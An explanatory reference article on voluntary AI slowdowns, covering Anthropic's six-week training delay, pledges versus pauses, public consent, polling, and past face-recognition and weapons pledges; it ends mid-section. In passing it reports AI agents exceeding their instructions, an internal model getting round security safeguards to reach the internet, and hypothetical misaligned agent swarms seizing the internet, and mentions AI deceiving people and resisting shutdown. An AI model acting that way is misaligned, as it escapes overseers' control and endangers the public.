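# Voluntary Slowdowns by AI Developers: When Self-Restraint Is Credible

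## What a voluntary slowdown is

A voluntary slowdown is a decision by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to hold back part of its work when no law requires it to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nobody had ordered the delay, and chief executive Dario Amodei said that no accident had prompted it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, which is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

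People outside Anthropic cannot watch its training computers, and the company itself will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to go on. What would give an outsider reason to believe a promise of this kind? The answer matters because the risks, such as large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over an AI system, would fall mostly on people who have no part in the decision.

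### Pledges, pauses, and what starts and ends them

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A *pledge* is a public promise by one or more of these companies to limit their own conduct where no law requires it. In the same announcement, Anthropic pledged to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

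A *pause* is a temporary but complete stop to a named activity. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September 2026. A *slowdown*, or *pacing*, means continuing an activity at a deliberately reduced rate. The 14-day wait is an example, since Anthropic's research goes on with older models. Companies and newspapers use these words loosely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are compatible because Anthropic paused one activity, the start of a large training run, which slowed the company's work as a whole. A *moratorium* is a pause that many parties in a field observe together, as would happen if every frontier developer stopped large training runs for the same six months. OpenAI's pause was not a moratorium because OpenAI stopped alone.

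A pause's *trigger* is the event or measurement that starts it. OpenAI's trigger is hard to identify. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reported that the company paused training hours after disclosing incidents in which its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Lotz attributes the September delay to an internal model that had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both accounts may be true, but when a company has not fixed the trigger in advance, outsiders can only reconstruct it from what the company chooses to disclose.

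An *exit condition* specifies what must be true before paused work may resume, and who decides whether it is. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It named no particular safeguard and reserved the decision for itself. Anthropic's condition is similar, because the company will extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a firmer arrangement, which Anthropic's chief science officer describes in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training (a lower loss means a more capable model). No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.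 Reaching the loss limit would trigger the slowdown, reaching the milestone would end it, and everyone would know both conditions in advance.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that sets the safeguards required at each level of model capability. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon until filters reliably block requests for that help.

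*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the work of building more capable successors, so that each speeds up the next. Amodei, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), describes a range from the routine use of models to write code for filtering data to a model that builds its successor, which builds its own, with no human intervention or understanding. He says AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon. A milder version is already visible. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, ABC News reported.

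### Where a developer can hold back

Work on a new model begins with research, in which staff test ideas on a small scale. The model then goes through pretraining, a long and expensive run in which it learns from a large amount of text. Further training teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. The developer's staff often use the model before the public can, including for research on the next one. The company then releases and sells it. A company can hold back at any of these stages without doing so at the others.

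| Stage | What a pause there would mean | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No experiments aimed at more capable models | Safety research; sale of existing models |
| Pretraining | No new large training run | Small experiments; further training and release of models that have finished pretraining |
| Internal use | Staff do not use the new model, or do not use it for capabilities research | The same research with the previous model |
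| Release | The public cannot use the new model | Internal use, including work on its successor |
| Sale for a given use | No customer may use the model for, say, choosing military targets | All other sales and all development |

Which stage matters depends on the danger. Withholding a model from release prevents most criminal misuse, provided nobody steals it. But stopping at release is too late if the worry is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, since it could do so before then. The model that Lotz describes as breaking out onto the internet was an internal one.

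Anthropic held back at several stages in the autumn of 2026. Besides delaying pretraining, it paused general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers (programs that detect misuse) and limited internal use of one model pending more tests, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that it would let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". A training run that starts in January can use any improvements in method that researchers found in November and December.

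Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used the group's model of AI development to estimate how much of a delay remains after this kind of catching up. The six-week pretraining delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

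Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total can exceed a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model. It stays modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent evidence, and the exact number of days deserves little weight. The mechanism is more convincing than the figures. A pause delays progress by less than its calendar length wherever work can shift to neighbouring stages.

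Pachocki's proposed limit has the same problem. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the later training stage, so a company could stay within a loss limit and keep making its models more capable by other means.

### Wise, credible, legitimate

Arguments about slowdowns often fail to separate whether a pause is wise, whether a promise to pause is credible, and whether the company is entitled to decide. A person can consistently answer yes to any one of these questions and no to the other two.

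Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether stopping AI development would be wise. Amodei opposes a full stop on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Much of their disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Amodei argued in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to need many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so sees no way to make the risk very small without a deal.

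A company that stops alone may make a good outcome less likely, as a commenter called RogerDearnaley argued under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a careful company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Dropping out would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but every rival can make the same calculation with itself as the careful company. The argument also assumes that the company's presence in the race has no effect on the others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

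Whether Anthropic will do what it announced is a separate question. A pledge is *credible* when an informed outsider has reason to expect the company to keep it even if that requires a sacrifice. Another commenter on the same post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later training anyway, in which case the "delay" would involve no sacrifice. Someone replied that an employee would surely expose such a public deception. That is some reason to believe Anthropic, but not a strong one, since it depends on an employee who knows the training schedule and is willing to speak. Lifland's estimate of two to three days is about how much the delay is worth, assuming it is real, so one can accept the estimate and trust Anthropic completely, or think six weeks extremely valuable and doubt that they will happen.

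Even if six weeks were exactly right and Anthropic were certain to keep its word, people could still dispute whether it was entitled to make that choice. A private company would have decided for everyone else how much risk is acceptable and what will count as safe enough in January. Companies often make decisions that affect strangers, and this is mostly tolerable because the effects are small or because people can refuse them, as a customer does by not buying. But Amodei's September essay raises the possibility that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which nobody could avoid by declining to use Claude or ChatGPT.

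*Public consent* is agreement by the people who bear a risk, given directly or through institutions entitled to decide for them. A company's good judgement does not replace it, just as a surgeon's skill does not justify operating on a conscious patient who has refused. A lack of consent is a reason for someone other than the company to take part in the decision, whether that decision is to continue or to pause. It does not automatically favour pausing. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a company that pauses is also deciding for strangers, including patients who would have wanted it to continue.

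Amodei and Lifland are closer on this than on the rest. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Lifland expects "many huge problems" with giving government the power to block dangerous training and releases, but he supports it because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks to the public against their own activities. Both are talking about *legitimacy*, the rightfulness of a decision, judged by who took part, how they made it and what it achieved.

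### From a unilateral pledge to a law

Limits on a developer can take several forms, which differ in how many others have a part in them.

A *unilateral pledge* binds only the company that makes it. Examples include Anthropic's 14-day wait and its September commitment to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. A company can adopt or drop such a pledge overnight, and its competitors take on no obligation in return. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it together.

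In a *joint pledge*, several companies promise the same restraint to one another and to the public. The proposals made in late 2026 had not led to such a pledge by early December. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the piece, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but an evolving limit restrains a company only if someone else decides when it moves, and the two principles don't specify who decides.

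In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, companies would individually adopt common limits. These would be matching unilateral pledges, since no company would have promised the others anything. Amodei notes that some useful forms of firmer coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

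A *pledge negotiated with government* involves a public authority but is not legally binding. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But a pledge signed by a government is not necessarily a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Trump had said only days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

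*Law* applies whether or not a company agrees, and the company cannot repeal it. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block a frontier model's release, or its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The legislation would also make companies wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14. Amodei presents the shorter period as an experiment, but the difference is also about what one would expect from a company that will accept more restraint once its rivals have to.

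## How to tell whether the public has consented

Nobody can opt out of the risk that an AI system escapes its developer's control, so the public can consent to that risk only in some way other than individual agreement. Philosophers and political theorists have proposed several ways, and pollsters have gathered a good deal of evidence about what Americans would say if asked.

### Four meanings of consent

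Individual informed consent is the rule in medical research, where each participant learns the risks and then agrees or declines. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) explains why this rule fails for collective risks such as a nuclear meltdown. The developer would have to find everyone affected, and any one of them could veto the project, however large its benefits to the rest. The information a rational person would want before agreeing may not exist either, because nobody yet knows what the technology will do.

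*Tacit consent* is agreement that others infer from a person's conduct. John Locke argued that anyone who merely travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Conduct shows consent only if the person could have refused without unbearable consequences.

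*Authorisation by an elected body* is how democracies usually handle collective risks. The neighbours of a nuclear power station help elect the legislature that sets its licensing rules and can change them, even though they have not each agreed to the station. But a legislature answers only to its own voters. The political theorists Fung and Gray describe people whose interests a state's decision profoundly affects but who have "no democratic avenue" for influencing it. Kenyans, for example, cannot vote in elections for the US Congress, which can limit what a Californian company trains.

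The *all-affected principle* holds that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them, wherever they live. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about democracy, that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces beyond their control. It is hard to determine who counts as affected, because that depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who votes. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, concluded that a coherent version must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Goodin's later *Democratically Binding* (2011) limits what people may vote on, though ideally not who may vote.

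A worldwide electorate would be absurd for a town's parking rules, but it fits the loss of control over a powerful AI system because everyone in the world is at risk. No institution can poll that electorate, so the principle that everyone at risk should have a say is more useful for measuring how far a national authorisation falls short than as a procedure.

### New technology as an experiment on society

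Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have little operational experience of it. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of familiar design is not. Putting an experimental technology into use amounts to an experiment on society, whether or not its makers see it that way. The makers also face what David Collingridge called the control dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but it may be too entrenched to change by the time they are clear.

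To work out when such an experiment is acceptable, van de Poel compared three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule) and adapted their requirements into sixteen conditions. Seven concern harm. They include containing the risks, scaling up gradually, and being able and willing to stop. Four others take the place of individual consent:

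- the subjects are informed;
- democratically legitimised bodies approve the experiment;
- the subjects can influence how it is set up, run and stopped;
- the subjects can withdraw.

Because a majority could approve sacrificing a minority, van de Poel also requires that vulnerable people be protected, that hazards and benefits be distributed fairly, and that any harm be either reversible or compensated.

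Frontier AI development falls short on the four conditions that replace consent. Developers inform the public about some incidents and tests, but they choose which. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), the United States had passed no federal law on AI by late October 2026, so no legislature there had approved the work. The public influences the work through elections fought on many other issues. Nobody can opt out of the risk of a large cyberattack.

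The right to withdraw is a weak point in van de Poel's framework. Van de Poel rejects individual consent partly because risks can be collective, but individuals can't withdraw from a collective risk either. When the harm would be both collective and irreversible, withdrawal and compensation can do little, so consent depends mostly on approval and the power to stop.

### What Americans tell pollsters

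A poll is evidence of whether people would give their approval if asked, though it cannot authorise anything. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's survey on the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) report a later survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked about a trade-off between speed and rules.

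The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published the fullest survey on superintelligence, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. Mousicos describes a shorter survey that Bryson Gillette ran a year later. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the best evidence on question wording.

| Poll | Sample | What people had to choose | Answers |
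|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| AP-NORC (Labow; Ortutay and Sanders) | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
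| Gallup | Nationally representative, US adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | Keep rules 80%, as quickly as possible 9%, unsure 11% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed, if at all | Never 30%, only once confirmed safe and controllable 34%, as quickly as possible 5% |
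| Bryson Gillette, 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 | Views on companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | Oppose 58% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | Standards 66%, ban 21% |

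Polls consistently find that many Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew and AP-NORC found nearly the same share saying so seven months apart, and an Economist/YouGov poll put it at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The other answers vary more. In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's, nearly everyone chose one of three answers, and more people than in Pew's were content with the pace or wanted it faster. Events between February and September may explain part of the difference, but some people probably have no settled view and pick an answer when they have to.

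People who think AI is moving too fast also do not necessarily support a particular remedy. Voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute preferred a ban to no regulation by almost four to one, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by three to one. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. These answers are consistent, since the ban covered everything more powerful than today's systems, but an advocate could mislead people by quoting only one of them. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports high support for a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The institute's results suggest that this support would drop if voters could choose strict standards instead.

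Most people still favor caution when a poll question mentions a drawback. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a 77% to 23% split in favor of getting AI right even if progress is slower. But the wording of these questions may inflate support for caution, because few people will tell a pollster that they are against being careful or getting things right.

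The Future of Life Institute's survey needs particular care because the institute released it with a call for a ban. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description is reasonably balanced, but most people would not encounter the subject this way. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, then said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it counts as opponents about 11% who were happy with development through normal business processes and another 16% whom the pollster classed as ambiguous. The 64% who answered "never" or "only once safe" are the better measure of opposition.

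### How much people know

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works. The researchers also asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and found a gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew.

Whether better-informed people would give a different answer depends on how "informed" is defined. Bryson Gillette scored its respondents on what present AI can do. Among high scorers, 77% thought the prospect of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. The quiz favored people who already worried about control, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so this gap is weak evidence that informed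 people worry more. Among those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI.

Party loyalty also affects confidence in AI. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%, and overall confidence barely moved. The change of president is more likely to explain these shifts than a change in what either group knew about the technology. The parties remain close on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

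### What deliberation adds

A deliberative exercise gives people information and a chance to argue before they answer, in order to get past their first reactions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. The resulting rules overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own principles and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. That year Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also ran a forum for Meta in which some 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. Participants were broadly willing to accept humanlike chatbots as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

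In both cases the company wanted advice about a product. Neither exercise covered whether anyone should build much more capable systems, how fast, or at what risk to people who never use them. Amodei lists time for "the necessary public deliberations" among the benefits of slowing down. A slowdown provides that time, but somebody still has to organise the deliberation and agree to be bound by the result.

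### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

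The Statement has two conditions, and even a perfect safety case would satisfy only one of them. Stuart Russell, another signatory, described the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which omits the second condition, public agreement. Under that condition, companies would wait until the public agreed, rather than proceeding unless the public stops them, as they do now.

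The Statement specifies no threshold, procedure or electorate for determining whether the public has agreed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had never asked "humanity" whether their work was acceptable, and added, "We did". The institute had surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The condition of public consent can become less prominent once someone drafts the details, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The paper cites the Statement and proposes a treaty to implement such a prohibition, under an executive council whose initial members would be the United States and China.

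In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz answers a similar complaint from the policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball argued that any workable version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, because stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a powerful global body. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz, who signed, sees the Statement as a way for people to learn how many others share their view. That is a fair defence of a petition, but using "strong public buy-in" as a test of consent requires the details that the Statement leaves out.

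### Use, precedent and the cost of waiting

More than a billion people use AI, which is good evidence that they value the products they have but no evidence that they accept the risks of the next system. Half of American adults do not use chatbots, according to Pew, and they bear the same collective risks as the half who do. Using AI also does not imply approving of it. Younger Americans use AI more than older Americans, yet 48% of adults under 30 expect its effect on society to be negative, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use rose while opinions worsened. Nobody can consent through an act they are unaware of, and one in ten Americans is not sure whether they have read an AI summary in their search results.

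A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the Statement's conditions. Probably none has, which is a strong objection to any version of consent that requires a referendum. It is a weaker objection to van de Poel's version, which asks for approval by a legitimate body. Societies routinely require such approval for medicines and nuclear plants, and in the 1970s the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a board of citizens review DNA research. Most earlier technologies also spread slowly enough for lawmakers to react to the first harms, but they might not get that chance with a technology where a single failure could be catastrophic.

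A better argument for public consent is that elected leaders have considered slowing AI and declined. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because of competition with China, and his office entitles him to make some decisions of this kind. His opposition is closer to authorisation than a user's opening an app is. But rejecting a general slowdown is different from examining a particular system and approving its risks, and he can speak at most for Americans. 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI, and 39% trust neither party to handle it well.

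The hardest objection to answer is that people who would lose by a delay have not consented to it either. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI brings cures forward, more people will die with each year of delay, and they cannot opt out. In a Bryson Gillette poll, 83% of Americans said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, concede that it would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities.

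One reply is that a delay can end, while a catastrophe may be permanent. This is true for humanity as a whole but not for a patient who dies waiting. Another is that withholding a benefit differs morally from imposing a danger. A hospital needs a patient's consent to try a risky drug on them, but not to decline to develop the drug. That distinction carries some weight, though less when a government forbids others to provide the benefit. A third reply could cite the Gallup and Fox News majorities for going slowly, but those polls described the downside as slower development or competition with China, never as later treatments. The objection therefore partly succeeds, and the same institutions should weigh both sets of strangers. How much weight each person should get is unsettled. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine whether people with more at stake should have more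 votes, a rule that would favour the gravely ill on one side and perhaps the young on the other.

### A test for missing consent

The test below is this reference's own synthesis. It applies to one activity at a time, such as training a model to design its successors, because people may accept one kind of AI work and reject another.

1. Can people escape the risk by their own choice, at a cost they can reasonably bear? If so, individual choice is enough and the other questions do not arise.
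2. If not, has a body that represents the people at risk, and that was free to refuse, approved the activity?
3. Did that body know what the developer knew about the risk?
4. Can it still stop the activity if the danger turns out to be greater than it thought?

If the answer to question 2 is no, the public has not consented. If the answer to question 2 is yes but the answer to question 3 or 4 is no, people agreed to something other than what they are getting. If the body represents only some of the people at risk, its approval counts as consent only for the people it represents.

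Polls can show that the public's silence does not mean acceptance, though they cannot turn a refusal into consent. To show this, a majority should persist across several wordings of the question, including one that offers a moderate alternative. In the United States, opposition to leaving advanced AI unregulated meets this standard, but support for a ban does not. Only 8% of likely voters preferred no regulation to mandatory standards.

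Most everyday risks of a consumer chatbot pass at question 1. Training aimed at superintelligence fails at question 2, since no legislature has approved it and the White House accord is not law. A halt lasting decades would also fail at question 2 if companies imposed it by themselves. A pause of a few months is easier to justify, because a legislature can still decide either way when the pause ends.

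## Which kinds of AI work might warrant a pause

Public consent is missing for a great deal of AI work, so its absence does not show which parts are worth stopping. Five questions narrow the choice:

1. Who bears the harm? A company that endangers strangers needs a better reason to continue than one that endangers only itself and its adult customers.
2. Can those people opt out, at a cost they can reasonably bear?
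3. Is the harm reversible? People can learn from a mistake they can repair, but they have to prevent an irreparable one in advance.
4. Is the work separable from the rest of AI? If nobody can say where the dangerous work ends, a pause will stop either too much or nothing.
5. Could outsiders see that the work had stopped?

The answers about victims, opting out and reversibility indicate how valuable a pause would be. Separability and visibility indicate whether a company could carry one out and convince others that it had. A pause tends to be hardest to define and check where it would be most valuable. Amodei's ranking of possible agreements between governments fits this pattern. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, while testing models before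 release would be harder to agree on and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

Companies can limit either how a model is used or what it can do. A use limit bars some customers from using an existing model for some purposes. Under a capability limit, the developer avoids creating an ability or withholds the model that has it from the public. Use limits usually cost less because the company gives up only some sales.

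### Police face recognition

Face recognition software can suggest who is in a photograph by comparing it with a database of known faces. Three large companies withdrew it from police within days of one another in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for one year. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell the technology to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

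The people most at risk are those whom facial recognition software wrongly matches to a suspect. They did not buy the software, and they cannot easily avoid showing their faces in public. The ACLU (2021), a civil liberties group, argued that the technology had already led to false arrests and wrongful imprisonment. A court can free and compensate the victims, so the harm is partly reversible. The work is also easy to separate from the rest of AI because a seller can turn away one class of customer and keep the others, which helps explain how three companies could act so quickly.

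The main argument against such a pause is that face recognition also helps find people such as trafficking victims and missing children. Amazon let organisations that search for them keep using Rekognition. Another objection is that police could buy from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC, so the withdrawals affected who sold the technology more than whether police had it.

On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a moratorium on "police use" of Rekognition, its facial-recognition software, but soon narrowed it. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports, based on archived service terms, that a limit to "criminal investigations" first appeared on 26 June. Amazon extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021. In January 2024, a US Department of Justice inventory revealed that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the ban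 covered only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, that Rekognition has many other functions, and that nothing in the inventory showed a breach. The FBI declined to comment on which functions it could use.

The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still include the ban, with an exception for finding missing persons. The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which suggests that Amazon lets some investigators outside police departments use it. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon says it has kept its promise.

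In November 2026 the Guardian reported, citing leaked documents, that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's platform for facial recognition and analysis of Palestinians (recounted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). If the report is correct, this use was outside the pledge, which covered police departments but not militaries, although the people in the photographs had no more choice than an American suspect has.

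IBM returned to facial recognition in 2023 with a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office. The plans included matching faces for immigration officials and later for police. Wilding points out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM itself had described this kind of one-to-many matching in 2020 as the type most likely to serve mass surveillance. IBM answered that the platform was not "general purpose" and could not take in video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd. The argument over "general purpose", which Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* also covers, is hard to settle because the public had no definition of the term to hold IBM to.

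Microsoft's pledge has lasted best. The company's *Transparency note* for the product still bars US police departments from using it, and customers must acknowledge the rule when they set up the service. Microsoft has since prohibited police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras, and it turned down a Californian police department that wanted to do this, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Microsoft said its pledge would end when a national law was in place, but Congress has not passed one. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reported that legislators were still trying in September 2026 to pass a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation for such systems. A pause that waits for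 a law can therefore last for years.

Outsiders learned of the FBI's and IBM's projects from records of public contracts. Work for armed forces and intelligence agencies is harder to see.

### Weapons and mass surveillance

Google made the best-known pledge in this area in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It let its Maven contract lapse and listed applications it would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, these included weapons, other technologies meant mainly to injure people or directly help someone do so, and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms".

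On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy advocacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise. Competition with other countries was not new in 2025, and the pledge did not say that competition could end it, but Google was able to drop the pledge just by editing the page.

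In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses that Anthropic refused to allow: mass surveillance of people inside the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted the right to "any lawful use". Because the limits were in Anthropic's contracts, the government had to ask the company to give them up.

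The two refusals rest on different arguments. Amodei thinks autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence and does not oppose them in principle, but objects that present models are too unreliable and that proper oversight does not exist. This refusal is therefore a pause with a rough exit condition, which Anthropic offered to work with the department to meet.

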